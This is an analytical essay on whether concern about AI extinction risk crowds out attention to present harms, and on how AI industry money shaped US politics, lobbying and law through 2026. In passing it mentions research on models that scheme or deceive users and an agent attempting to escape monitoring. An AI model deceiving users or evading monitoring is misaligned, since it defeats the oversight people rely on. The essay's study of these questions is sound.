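Chinasa Okolo (2025) made a similar complaint about rich and poor countries in *A new writing series*, a commentary for Brookings, writing that the dominant approach to AI safety mainly serves institutions in high-income nations and often favors abstract future scenarios over harms to marginalized communities. Okolo saw a Western bias in common tests of AI models, which rely on American law, history and culture, and suggested adding exams such as the one West African students take at the end of secondary school. But a test built around American knowledge would suit Ghana poorly whether or not its designers were concerned about extinction.

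Other critics think the distraction is deliberate. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) reports that Timnit Gebru sees talk of existential risk as a diversion by people who invest heavily in AI companies. That accusation doesn't depend on these people being insulated from present harms, since an executive who knew exactly what harm a product was doing would have the most to gain from diverting attention from it.

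### Comfort and fear

There is little direct evidence that comfort makes people fear catastrophe. Quinnipiac found that Americans' optimism about AI rises with income, so comfort may make people less worried. Fear of losing control of AI is also common among the general public. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* quotes an accusation that wealthy people in the global North try to minimize future suffering "while remaining ignorant of actual suffering", but this is a moral criticism rather than empirical evidence.

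People who prioritize extinction risk usually cite its scale. Silva (2026) quotes two of them critically in *Whose Safety?*. Max Tegmark, who cofounded the Future of Life Institute, said that once everyone is extinct, "all these other issues cease to even matter". Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, considered replacement by a smarter digital intelligence a more serious threat than bias and discrimination.

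Someone who had suffered discrimination could accept that reasoning if they thought extinction was likely enough. But someone whose loan application an algorithm has just rejected needs help this month. Comfort may affect how far ahead people can look, even if it isn't the reason they fear extinction.

### Hoes and Gilardi's experiments

Researchers can more easily test whether worry about one risk reduces worry about another. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 people, run between February and June 2024. The first recruited 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

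Each participant saw five news headlines with short introductions about existential risks, immediate risks or AI's benefits, or saw no headlines. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that the writing style would not differ between groups. Participants then rated whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how much they would matter.

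The table shows the effect of reading about existential risk. An asterisk marks results that remained statistically significant after the researchers corrected for running many tests.

| Rating | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
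| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

If concern about catastrophe distracted people from present harms, the last three rows should show negative results. The only negative result is a drop of 0.42 points in Study 2, which narrowly missed significance after the correction (p = 0.051). Study 3, which was larger, did not reproduce it. Study 3's p-value implies a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4, so a drop as large as the one in Study 2 is unlikely. In every group, people thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

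The experiments have some limits. Participants rated each harm separately, so they could score everything highly, whereas a limited budget forces people to choose between harms. They also read five headlines in one sitting, whereas critics worry about years of news coverage. And they were paid survey respondents, while the people who set research budgets are mostly foundation staff, executives and officials.

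In a University of Zurich statement, Hoes concluded only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems. A LessWrong post, *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, went further and treated the study as proof that the distraction claim is false. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) is closer to Hoes's reading. It counts the result as evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves open the effect on funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

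### Research papers

A foundation can't spend the same money on both preventing catastrophe and addressing present harms, even though people can worry about both. But one field can grow without shrinking the other, because total spending can grow and the money may come from other sources.

The most detailed figures on research come from Silva's study, which used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten leading AI conferences. Safety papers rose from 34 in 2020 to 1,282 in 2025, or from 0.5 to 6.4 percent of all papers. Papers on AI ethics, which covers harms such as discrimination and loss of privacy, rose from 318 to 1,213 and stayed at about 5 to 7 percent. Together, the two fields grew from about 5 to 12 percent of papers, so safety gained its share mostly from the rest of machine learning rather than from ethics.

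Ethics' share of papers at the seven mainstream conferences on machine learning and language processing had fallen to 4.2 percent by 2025. Ethics research might also have grown faster everywhere if safety had not attracted so many students and so much funding, but paper counts can't show whether it would have.

Most of the safety papers were not directly about catastrophe. Almost three-quarters were on interpretability, alignment training or red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses). Only 28 of the 2,182 safety papers from all six years were mainly about scheming, dangerous capabilities, biological risks or controlling untrusted models, though some of that work appears on forums instead of at conferences. Companies also have commercial reasons to want models that follow instructions and resist attacks, so fear of extinction explains only part of the field's growth.

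Silva sides with the critics because of what the safety papers leave out. Only 11 percent of safety abstracts mentioned harm to people or social groups, compared with 78 percent of ethics abstracts, and no safety abstract named Black communities. Part of this difference comes from Silva's definitions, which put most research on social bias under ethics. Silva therefore also checked the wording of 254 papers focused on race, regardless of category, and found only three that described racial harm as a safety issue.

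The number of race-focused ethics papers rose from 17 to 69 a year over the same period, so the growth of safety research did not stop this work. The separation between the two fields may still do harm. Several of the ethics papers found that filters for toxic language, or alignment training, worked badly for speakers of African American English. These are flaws in safety researchers' tools, but a researcher who reads only safety papers could easily miss them.

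Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured the separation between AI safety and AI ethics in 6,442 papers. More than 80 percent of collaborations stayed within one field, and 5 percent of papers accounted for over 85 percent of the connections between the two fields. If the fields employ different people, safety is less likely to have taken researchers away from ethics. However, about half of the researchers with at least two papers used terms from both fields, so some could probably have worked in either.

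### Company staff and grants

Lazar and Nelson's remark about trust-and-safety teams describes two things that happened at about the same time, but doesn't establish that one caused the other. Many technology companies laid off staff of all kinds in 2022 and 2023, and Twitter made some of the deepest cuts after Elon Musk bought it. Teams that work on future risks have also been cut. In May 2024 OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team, which had been looking for ways to control AI more capable than people.

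Reorganizations make staff numbers hard to interpret. Albergotti (2024), in *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'*, reports that Google moved 90 percent of an AI ethics group into its Trust and Safety team. The ethics group shrank, but the people who left it joined a team that deals with current harms. Companies rarely publish staff numbers for both catastrophic risk and present harms, so outsiders can't tell whether growth in one has reduced the other.

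Critics also say that talk of doom makes AI seem powerful and so attracts investors. Investment in generative AI did increase nearly eightfold in 2023, to $25.2 billion. But Swoboda and colleagues think ChatGPT is a simpler explanation, because it excited investors and alarmed researchers at the same time.

In philanthropy, AI safety may compete for money with global health rather than with AI ethics, the trade-off critics usually describe. If Coefficient Giving spent less on AI safety, the money might go to malaria prevention rather than to research on biased algorithms. If so, spending on AI safety still leaves less money to help poor people, but comparing AI safety with AI ethics would not reveal that loss.

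### Laws passed in 2025 and 2026

American state legislatures have focused much more on present harms than on catastrophic risk. In the Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI* (2025), AI safety accounted for 5.4 percent of state AI bills and frontier or foundation models for another 2.9 percent. Government use of AI accounted for 14.6 percent, employment for 9.6 percent and health for 8.8 percent.

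The laws that passed follow a similar pattern. MultiState's *2025 Enacted AI Laws* (2025) counted 136 by late November, 65 of them on deepfakes. *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Babwah Brennen, 2026) used a different count and found 159 AI laws in all of 2025 and 109 more by July 1, 2026. The table compares four subjects.

| Subject of state laws | 2025 | 2026, to July 1 |
|---|---|---|
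| Data centers (counted separately from AI laws) | 37 | 28 |
| Companion chatbots | 2 | 14 |
| Safety rules for frontier developers | 2 | 0 (Illinois had passed a bill) |
| Broad protection from algorithmic discrimination | 0 | Colorado narrowed its existing law |

The two frontier laws, in California and New York, make up about 1 percent of the 268 AI laws in Babwah Brennen's count. Illinois has since become the third state with such a law, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The Illinois law requires independent audits of certain large developers, according to *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year* (Jones, 2026), written for a technology trade association.

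Counting laws is a crude way to measure attention. One frontier AI law can take more of a legislature's time than a dozen short ones on deepfakes, and 110 of MultiState's 136 laws put no requirements on private companies that build or use AI. One of Utah's laws mainly clarifies that fraud committed with AI is still fraud. Many of the data center laws protect residents, for example from higher electricity bills, but others reduce taxes or simplify permits for the industry.

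Broad laws against algorithmic discrimination have failed, but probably not because of attention to catastrophe. Their failure is still the critics' best evidence, since algorithmic discrimination is one of the harms they most often say is neglected. Virginia's governor vetoed a bill on it in 2025, and Colorado delayed its law and then cut it back. Babwah Brennen thinks that pressure from the Trump administration influenced which laws states passed. A December 2025 executive order set up a task force to challenge state AI laws but said that rules on child safety and data centers should survive, and states have been active in both areas. The administration also opposed state rules for frontier models, so its pressure worked against efforts to address both discrimination and catastrophe.

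California has dealt with both kinds of risk at once. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom signed bills on deepfakes but vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models, partly because it did not cover smaller systems that might be just as dangerous. He signed a revised version in 2025. *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) reports that in 2026 the legislature passed a bill to stop employers from relying solely on software to discipline or fire workers, a practice no other state bans.

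### AI summits

An international summit cannot cover every subject. When Britain announced the first AI Safety Summit, held at Bletchley Park in November 2023, it limited the agenda mostly to frontier models, so concern about catastrophe did push other subjects aside for those two days. In *A shrinking path to safety*, published by the Edinburgh Futures Institute, Shannon Vallor and Ewa Luger objected that this agenda excluded supposedly "low risk" systems already in use, and asked for whom the risk was low.

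Swoboda and colleagues reply that international meetings naturally focus on global problems, just as climate summits put warming ahead of habitat loss. Nelson told Albergotti that the US vice president gave a speech at the time of the summit that went beyond frontier models to cover young people's mental health, fraud against older people and the surveillance of workers.

Later summits are a better test of whether concern about catastrophe competes with concern about present harms. If it did, present harms should have gained attention as catastrophe lost it. But Brookings' *AI safety and security can enable innovation in Global Majority countries* says the 2025 Paris summit celebrated innovation and large funding commitments and treated regulation as a possible obstacle. Enthusiasm for economic growth can evidently displace both concerns.

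### Shared causes and remedies

Present harms may also make a catastrophe more likely. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that AI's effects on society and politics can worsen other existential risks, even if nobody builds a rogue superintelligence. For example, disinformation that destroyed trust in health officials could make an engineered pandemic deadlier. The paper proposes ways this could happen but doesn't estimate how likely they are.

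Some remedies could reduce both present harms and catastrophic risks. In MINT Lab's *Response to Statement on Existential Risk*, Lazar, who criticized the safety agenda in *Science*, joined Jeremy Howard and Arvind Narayanan in arguing that working on better-understood risks from existing systems is the best protection against existential risk. Tech Policy Press' *From Doomsday to Due Diligence* suggests a confidential database of AI near misses, modeled on the one used in aviation. It could record a chatbot's bad medical advice as well as an agent's attempt to escape monitoring.

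In practice, these tools often cover only one kind of risk. Many frontier labs publish frameworks that specify which dangerous model abilities would require extra safeguards. Silva notes that most of these cover weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control but have no comparable trigger for discrimination. NVIDIA's framework is an exception because it sends "unlawful discrimination at scale" to an ethics committee for review. An audit that checks only whether a model helps people make bioweapons would not help a tenant rejected by biased software.

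Reducing present harms and preventing catastrophe sometimes require different work. Swoboda and colleagues accept that removing biased and toxic text from training data might reduce current harms but do little about existential risk, so a team with one month to spare would have to choose between the two goals. They still consider the distraction argument largely unsupported. Many of their rebuttals rely on a few selected examples. Co-author Risto Uuk also works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk.

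Researchers also disagree about whether the term "AI safety" should cover both present harms and catastrophe. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) argues that it should include bias, misinformation and privacy, and that people should judge each effort on its merits. Eliezer Yudkowsky told Albergotti that extinction and unfair loans are different problems and need different names. He also suspected that researchers who study bias were broadening the term to undermine work against extinction, the reverse of the complaint that concern about extinction draws attention away from present harms.

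### Who would suffer in a catastrophe

A catastrophe would hurt poor people too, and anything short of extinction would probably hurt them most. A wealthy household could leave a city during a pandemic or live on its savings if cyberattacks closed the banks. The Brookings article on the Global Majority makes the same point about countries, arguing that those with the fewest resources are the least able to absorb a large shock. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), by a former academic director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, asks why people shouldn't care about both present harms and catastrophic risks.

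This is a good answer to anyone who calls catastrophe a rich person's problem, but it doesn't show how likely a catastrophe is or how much to spend on preventing one. People in poorer countries might reasonably prefer to spend the money on hospitals, which would help both in a pandemic and in ordinary years.

### The genetic fallacy

Even if insulation explained why some people in San Francisco fear rogue AI, they could still be right. Rejecting a belief only because of where it came from is the genetic fallacy. The chemist August Kekulé said he thought of benzene's ring structure while dreaming of a snake biting its own tail. Later experiments confirmed the ring, even though dreams are an unreliable source of ideas about chemistry.

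The origin of a belief does matter when other people are relying on the believer's word. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a certain danger is real, and then hears AI researchers warn about it. If the researchers would give that warning 90 percent of the time when the danger was real and 30 percent of the time when it wasn't, the listener's estimate should rise to 25 percent:

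0.10 × 0.90 / (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.30) = 0.25

Now suppose insulation makes the researchers so anxious that they would give the warning 90 percent of the time whether or not the danger is real. The warning is then not evidence for or against the danger, so the estimate should stay at 10 percent. Insulation can therefore be a reason to ignore a warning, but not a reason to think the danger is less likely than it seemed before the warning.

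How much a researcher's social circle matters depends on the evidence behind the researcher's belief. Hoes and Gilardi mention a survey in which the median machine learning researcher gave a 5 percent chance that human-level AI would lead to outcomes such as human extinction. Estimates like this rest on judgment, so it is fair to ask whom the respondents talk to and what they might be missing. An experiment in which a model deceives its user depends much less on the researcher's social circle, because a skeptic can repeat it. The same standard applies to an executive whose stock depends on optimism about AI and to a critic who competes with safety researchers for grants.

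Social background can also affect which dangers people investigate. Researchers' fears could all be justified, and they could still overlook a problem that none of them has had. For example, better evidence about rogue AI would not reveal a fault in tenant-screening software. Someone would have to check the software or talk to rejected applicants.

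## How far does AI wealth set government policy?

Insiders' fears and blind spots affect other people mainly through government. In the United States, wealthy people in AI have paid for election campaigns, lobbied officials, taken government jobs, funded the salaries of policy staff, and supplied expertise that officials lack. Their money seems to have had little effect on who won the 2026 midterm elections. It has probably had more effect on the details of particular laws and on which proposals officials hear about.

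### How 17 experts described capture

*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with 17 experts on American AI policy about regulatory capture, in which an industry bends the policy meant to regulate it. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, and 13 mentioned advocacy, which includes lobbying. Ten mentioned companies' influence over academic research, and nine mentioned their control over what officials know. Seven described officials who defer to people of high status, and seven described influence over the media.

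The experts mainly feared no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that overemphasizes some goals at the expense of others. The third could result from the AI safety community's influence as well as from companies', if legislators spent all their time on the community's worries about catastrophe.

These numbers measure how many experts mentioned a channel, not how well it works. To show capture, a researcher would also need to know what the government would have done without the industry's efforts, which interviews can't establish. The interviews took place before the AI industry had a large election fund of its own.

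### Leading the Future and Public First

A super PAC is a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it doesn't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, the best-known network of AI super PACs, started in August 2025. It favors light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. Marc Andreessen and his business partner, Ben Horowitz, each gave it $25 million, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave another $25 million, according to *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026).

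Outsiders can check only part of the Leading the Future network's finances. Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry’s $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026) reports that election filings showed the network raised $50.8 million in 2025 and had $49.6 million left at year's end. The network told NOTUS (2026) that it had raised $125 million and had $70 million left, but that count included nonprofit advocacy groups, which generally don't have to name their donors. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) summarizes a report in The Intercept that the network also routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations. A watchdog group alleges that this broke disclosure rules. Leading the Future did not respond to The Intercept.

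Public First, its main rival, wants stronger safeguards. According to Gage (2026), in *The AI Factions*, Anthropic has given $40 million to the network's nonprofit arm, and Dario Amodei has given $1 million of his own. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, reports that Anthropic barred the nonprofit from spending the company's money on elections. That condition may matter less than it seems to, because the nonprofit could use Anthropic's gift for its other costs and ask its remaining donors for campaign money.

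Each network has one arm for Democrats and one for Republicans. The researcher Molly White said in Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) that the conflict between the networks mirrors the commercial rivalry between OpenAI and Anthropic. Meta funds its own super PACs in Texas and California.

White's tracker shows $79 million in AI super PAC spending across 68 House and Senate seats. Gage, using a tracker from Transformer, reports $72.3 million, of which $27.9 million came from Leading the Future's side and $44.4 million from groups that favor more regulation. Most of the AI money in this election therefore supported tighter rules, although much of that money came from people at a frontier lab. Some of the rest came from people with other interests. For example, Guardrails Alliance, which wants to make AI money politically toxic, draws on AI workers and on unions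 of teachers and professors.

### The races

The two networks opposed each other directly in New York and Florida. The table also includes three races in which one of them spent money on a prominent candidate.

| Race | Spending | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New York's 12th District, Democratic primary | Over $8.1 million against Alex Bores (Leading the Future); about $15 million for him (Public First) | Bores lost |
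| Florida's 25th District | $259,574 for Jared Moskowitz, a Democrat (Leading the Future); $857,426 for Scott Singer, a Republican (Public First) | Moskowitz won, 51.5% to 46.4% |
| South Carolina, Senate | $4.8 million for Darline Graham, a Republican (Leading the Future's side) | Graham lost, 46.7% to 51.1% |
| Montana's 1st District | $590,428 for Aaron Flint, a Republican (Leading the Future) | Flint lost |
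| Nebraska, Senate | $274,485 for Pete Ricketts, a Republican (Public First) | Ricketts won, 50.3% to 43.7% |

Bores, a state legislator, had co-written New York's RAISE Act, one of the first state laws on frontier models. Sledge counted $21.3 million spent for or against him, out of the $50.7 million the two networks spent on all primaries. Leading the Future spent over $8 million to defeat him, and its opponents spent nearly twice as much to help him. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, is a Democrat with a similar position. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, points out that Lasher also campaigned on AI safety. Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, reports that Lasher told both sides to get lost.

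In Florida, Public First outspent its rival by more than three to one, but its candidate, Singer, lost. He was a Republican in a year when Democrats flipped more than 40 House seats, and party seems to explain most of the other results too. Of the general election candidates Gage names as backed by either network, all five Democrats won and seven of the eight Republicans lost.

Guardrails Alliance and a similar group, Tomorrow Together, had the most impressive record of the election. Between them they opposed ten candidates, including Senator Jon Husted of Ohio, whom both groups opposed, and all ten lost. But nine of the ten were Republicans, and Gage warns that the effect of the money is hard to separate from the effect of the Democratic wave.

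### Why win rates mislead

Leading the Future's high win rate earlier in the year doesn't by itself show that the industry's money affected the results. An article reposted by Rep. Lieu's office reported that 25 of the 28 candidates the group backed had won their primaries, one had lost, and two had yet to face voters. If each of the 26 candidates who had faced voters started with a 95 percent chance of winning, about 25 would be expected to win even if the money had no effect.

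The network copied its approach from Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC. In *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, White (2026) checked Fairshake's claim to have won 86 of 93 races. Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was a clear or likely favorite, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. The cryptocurrency industry as a whole spent $64 million trying to keep Sherrod Brown of Ohio out of the Senate, but he won.

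Donations to likely winners can still buy influence. A politician who didn't need the money may be grateful for it, and one who sees a rival badly beaten may avoid annoying the donor. White thinks that much of these groups' power in Congress comes from this kind of fear, and that their defeats in November have reduced it.

Election money may matter most in safe-seat primaries, because fewer people vote in them and the winner is almost certain to reach Congress. According to Axios' *OpenAI-linked PAC doubles down in Kentucky* (2026), Leading the Future spent $1.1 million to help two Republicans win House primaries in safe Republican districts in Georgia. Nobody knows whether they would have won without the money. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) concluded in July that no candidate was clearly winning or losing on AI alone.

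By autumn the network seemed to doubt that its support would help. Sledge found that only 5 percent of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general elections, even though Leading the Future had $34 million available in late October. Graham's opponent, Annie Andrews, had attacked Graham over the industry's money and nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". The network says it is saving for 2028. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

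The money helped make AI a campaign issue. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) reported that industry-backed groups had made the technology more visible to voters. The Information called Bores's defeat a Pyrrhic victory for his opponents, because their attacks turned a race that should have been quiet into national news. The donors helped set the political agenda, but politicians gave more speeches about AI when the donors had hoped for fewer.

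Some critics on the left think the rivalry between the networks matters less than what they have in common. The Nation (2026) objected that super PACs linked to OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic all opposed candidates who promised to take on the AI lobby, such as Nida Allam in North Carolina and Junaid Ahmed in Illinois. If so, voters could choose between two insider positions but had less chance to elect someone who rejected both. The argument would be stronger with evidence that Allam or Ahmed would otherwise have won.

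### Lobbying and the RAISE Act

Lobbyists can work on a bill long after an election. Six companies (Alphabet, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI) hired 307 federal lobbyists in the first quarter of 2026, according to The Reform Compass' *Paying for Power*. That is more than one for every two members of Congress. Many of them presumably also work on taxes, antitrust or chip exports, so the number overstates the effort devoted to AI rules.

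Lobbying by technology companies probably reduced the fines in New York's RAISE Act, but it did not stop the law. The legislature passed the bill in June 2025 with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. TechCrunch reported that Governor Kathy Hochul proposed to scale it back after technology companies lobbied against it. She signed it in December, after legislators agreed to cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million and bring the law closer to California's. Hochul may also have had her own reasons to want New York's rules to match those of California, where most frontier labs are based.

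Federal lobbying has been less successful. In 2025 several large technology companies and investors supported a ten-year ban on states enforcing their own AI laws. The House passed it as part of a budget bill, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Child-safety groups, state officials of both parties and musicians worried about imitations of their voices opposed the ban. Amodei had also called it too blunt, so the frontier labs were divided.

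### David Sacks in the White House

An appointment can give an insider more direct power than a donation can. Donald Trump made David Sacks, a San Francisco venture capitalist, his adviser on AI and cryptocurrency at the start of his second term. In November 2025 The New York Times reported that Sacks held 708 technology investments, at least 449 of them in companies with ties to AI. Sacks called the article a hoax. Government lawyers had given him ethics waivers on the grounds that he was selling many of his holdings and that those he kept were too small to affect his judgment.

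Less than two weeks after the article, Trump signed his executive order against state AI laws. In it, he told Sacks, an investor in the industry, to help draft a federal law that would override many of them. The Senate had just rejected a similar policy almost unanimously. Trump was already hostile to regulation and might well have signed a similar order with a different adviser, but helping to draft the law let Sacks influence which exceptions Congress would start from.

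People from the AI safety community have also worked in government, including Paul Christiano at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He and Sacks both came from the Bay Area's technology world but disagreed sharply about the dangers of AI. Insiders can therefore bring their views into government, but whose views are represented depends on who is president.

### Who pays for congressional staff?

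Congressional offices have small budgets and few technical staff, so they often accept fellows paid by outside organizations. In October 2023 Politico reported that the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit, had placed AI fellows in federal departments and on the staffs of the House Science Committee and the Senate Commerce Committee. Its main funder was Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving. Critics told Politico that the fellows steered Congress's attention toward speculative dangers and toward licenses for advanced AI, which could protect established labs from competition. Horizon replied that it had no policy agenda.

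Technology companies have paid for fellows too. Two months later, Politico reported that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia had supported AI fellowships run by the American Association for the Advancement of Science, which has placed scientists in Congress since the 1970s. A senator's office could therefore get free advice on AI from a fellow funded by safety donors or by technology companies, but would have had much more trouble finding one funded by a tenants' union.

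Fellows don't vote, and legislators choose which ones to host. Congress also never passed the licensing system that worried the critics. Still, a fellow may decide which experts testify at a hearing or which studies reach a senator, and that could affect which options are discussed in ways that voting records wouldn't show. Nobody has compared bills from offices that had AI fellows with bills from similar offices that didn't.

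### Company expertise

*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) explains why officials rely on the companies they might regulate. AI changes quickly, companies know much more about it than regulators do, and a few firms have most of the resources. Officials who realize how little they know ask for help from the people who know the most, who also have the most to gain from the answer, and this can skew policy even when nobody is corrupt.

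In September 2023 the Senate majority leader, Chuck Schumer, held the first of nine AI Insight Forums behind closed doors. The speakers included Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg, Bill Gates, Sam Altman and the heads of Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, along with union leaders, civil rights advocates and a few researchers. Schumer and three other senators published the resulting "roadmap" in May 2024. It left most questions about regulation to committees but called for at least $32 billion a year for non-military AI research and development.

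The Senate plan took that number from a report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, had chaired. The plan wasn't a law and committed no money, and many university scientists without AI fortunes also wanted the funding. But it shows the kind of influence most of Wei and colleagues' interviewees described, in which a proposal that insiders favor becomes the starting point for debate.

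Wei and colleagues recommended that governments develop more of their own technical expertise and find independent funding for research. Officials who could test a model themselves would depend less on its developer's description. But the people best qualified to run such tests have often worked at frontier labs, so a government that hired them could rely less on companies and still rely on people from the same social circle.

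### Amodei's proposals and Sacks's objection

In September 2026 Amodei called for slower AI development, and in November he published detailed proposals in "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2". He opposes a general pause but wants the law to require frontier labs to assess risks, submit to outside testing and accept evaluators inside their offices. Under his proposals, the government could block dangerous training, and a lab that built a much stronger model would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one.

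Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in December in *AI leaders beg*. He had accused Anthropic of the same thing in October 2025, writing that its fearmongering was driving state regulation that damaged startups. He would rather let the courts punish companies whose products cause harm than require government approval in advance, according to Constantin (2026) in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*. CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, which still described him as a top Trump adviser, quoted him as saying that fear of AI was "becoming a panic".

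The economic case for Sacks's charge is that compliance has fixed costs. If compliance cost $20 million a year, that would be about 0.02 percent of what Anthropic raised in its stock offering, but it could be all the money a new company had. A waiting period could also help the leading lab stay ahead, since a rival that built a much stronger model would have to pause before using it to make further progress. In September, Karpf (2026), a critic who supports regulation, pointed out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public when Amodei proposed to slow it down. Altman and Musk responded favorably, as one would expect if the plan suited established companies.

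Amodei can answer that the costs would fall mostly on companies like his. The proposals are for frontier labs, which can afford an audit if they can afford to train a frontier model. When Sacks made his earlier accusation, Amodei replied that Anthropic had supported exempting companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue from California's frontier law, and that startups were among its most important customers. The waiting period would also delay the leading company first, because it is the most likely to have a much stronger model. Altman's and Musk's support is also what one would expect if they were sincerely worried.

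The industry's history gives Amodei some support. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) opposes a central AI regulator but says technology companies have been "remarkably unlikely" to lobby for rules that shut out competitors. It says the greater worry is that doctors, lawyers, teachers and media companies would use a regulator to protect their jobs from AI.

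The details of a bill would show which side is closer to right. A law written for incumbents would have vague standards, a threshold low enough to cover small developers, and a regulator that depended on the labs for staff. A law that Anthropic had good reason to dislike would let officials block its most valuable training run and publish why. Amodei's proposal to give the government the power to block training is hard to explain as pure self-interest, unless he expects officials to use it mainly on other developers. Sacks also has interests, since he is a venture capitalist and his profession makes money from AI startups, but his argument about fixed costs could still be correct.

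### Do the rich usually get their way?

In *Testing Theories of American Politics*, the political scientists Gilens and Page (2014) tried to measure the influence of wealth across many subjects at once. They took 1,779 survey questions about proposed federal policies from 1981 to 2002 and checked whether the government adopted each policy within four years. They estimated support for each change among people at middle incomes and at the 90th income percentile, and recorded which powerful interest groups were for or against it.

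Gilens and Page found that the government adopted about 45 percent of the policy changes that four in five affluent people favored, but 18 percent of those that only one in five favored. Organized interest groups, especially business groups, also had a clear effect. The views of middle-income people made almost no difference once the study accounted for affluent people's views and interest groups.

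Critics replied that the affluent and the middle class mostly want the same things, which makes it hard to tell whose wishes the government follows. *When Do the Rich Win?* (Branham, Soroka and Wlezien, 2017) found that majorities of both groups agreed on 1,594 of the 1,779 questions. On the other 185, the affluent got their way 53 percent of the time and the middle class 47 percent. Another critic, Omar Bashir, noted that Gilens and Page's statistical model explained only about 7 percent of the variation in outcomes.

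Gilens and Page answered that people have no power of their own if they get what they want only because richer people want it too. If the middle class began to disagree with the rich more often, it might start to lose. The researchers therefore disagree partly about what counts as influence.

We can learn less about AI from this research than its fame suggests. A household at the 90th percentile is comfortable but far less wealthy than Andreessen, and technology founders' views on regulation differ from those of other millionaires.

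In Gilens and Page's data, the government adopted even changes that 80 percent of the public supported only about 43 percent of the time, because American institutions make it easier to block laws than to pass them. Congress's failure to pass a broad AI law is therefore weak evidence that the industry has captured Congress. But the same institutions probably make money go further for donors who want nothing to happen, such as Leading the Future's, than for donors who need Congress to act, such as Public First's.

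### The data center votes

The industry did worst on the issue that affected voters' neighborhoods. CNBC counted 41 local measures to restrict data centers on ballots in 10 states on November 3, 2026, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry lost 40 of them. Fortune counted 45 measures but also found only one industry victory, according to Political Wire's *One Town in America Voted in Favor of Data Centers* (2026).

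The ballot measures on data centers varied. *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026) quotes a Semafor passage reporting that Edgewater, Florida, put a ban in its city charter, while Perry, Ohio, set financial and operating conditions for large data centers that want tax breaks. Almost 20 of the measures were in Ohio. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) identifies utility costs and pollution as the main motives and adds that Black environmental organizers had fought these problems for years. Through these measures, people with little access to the industry put their own concerns on the ballot.

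The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, a town of about 940 people near Fargo. *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers* (Greenwood, 2026) reports that residents voted 325 to 105 against stricter reviews of large developments. The measure's requirements included an independent technical review and a public hearing, and it would not have affected the large data center already approved there. The mayor said the vote was not simply a referendum on data centers. In *Residents challenge narrative behind data center vote* (Minot Daily News, 2026), supporters of the measure said a campaign against it played a major role in its defeat, so the industry's one victory is not clear evidence that residents welcomed it.

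Opponents of data centers are more likely to get a measure on the ballot where they are already well organized, so their 40 victories in 41 votes probably overstate how often they would win elsewhere. But the opposition is widespread. *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms* (Rouhandeh, 2026) reports that seven in ten Americans oppose data centers in their communities. Democrats in more than 130 races for Congress or governor ran advertisements against technology companies or data centers. Sherrod Brown said "I do not work for data centers" in a victory speech quoted in *Democrats Target AI, Data Centers, Elon Musk and Big Tech* (Hendrix, 2026).

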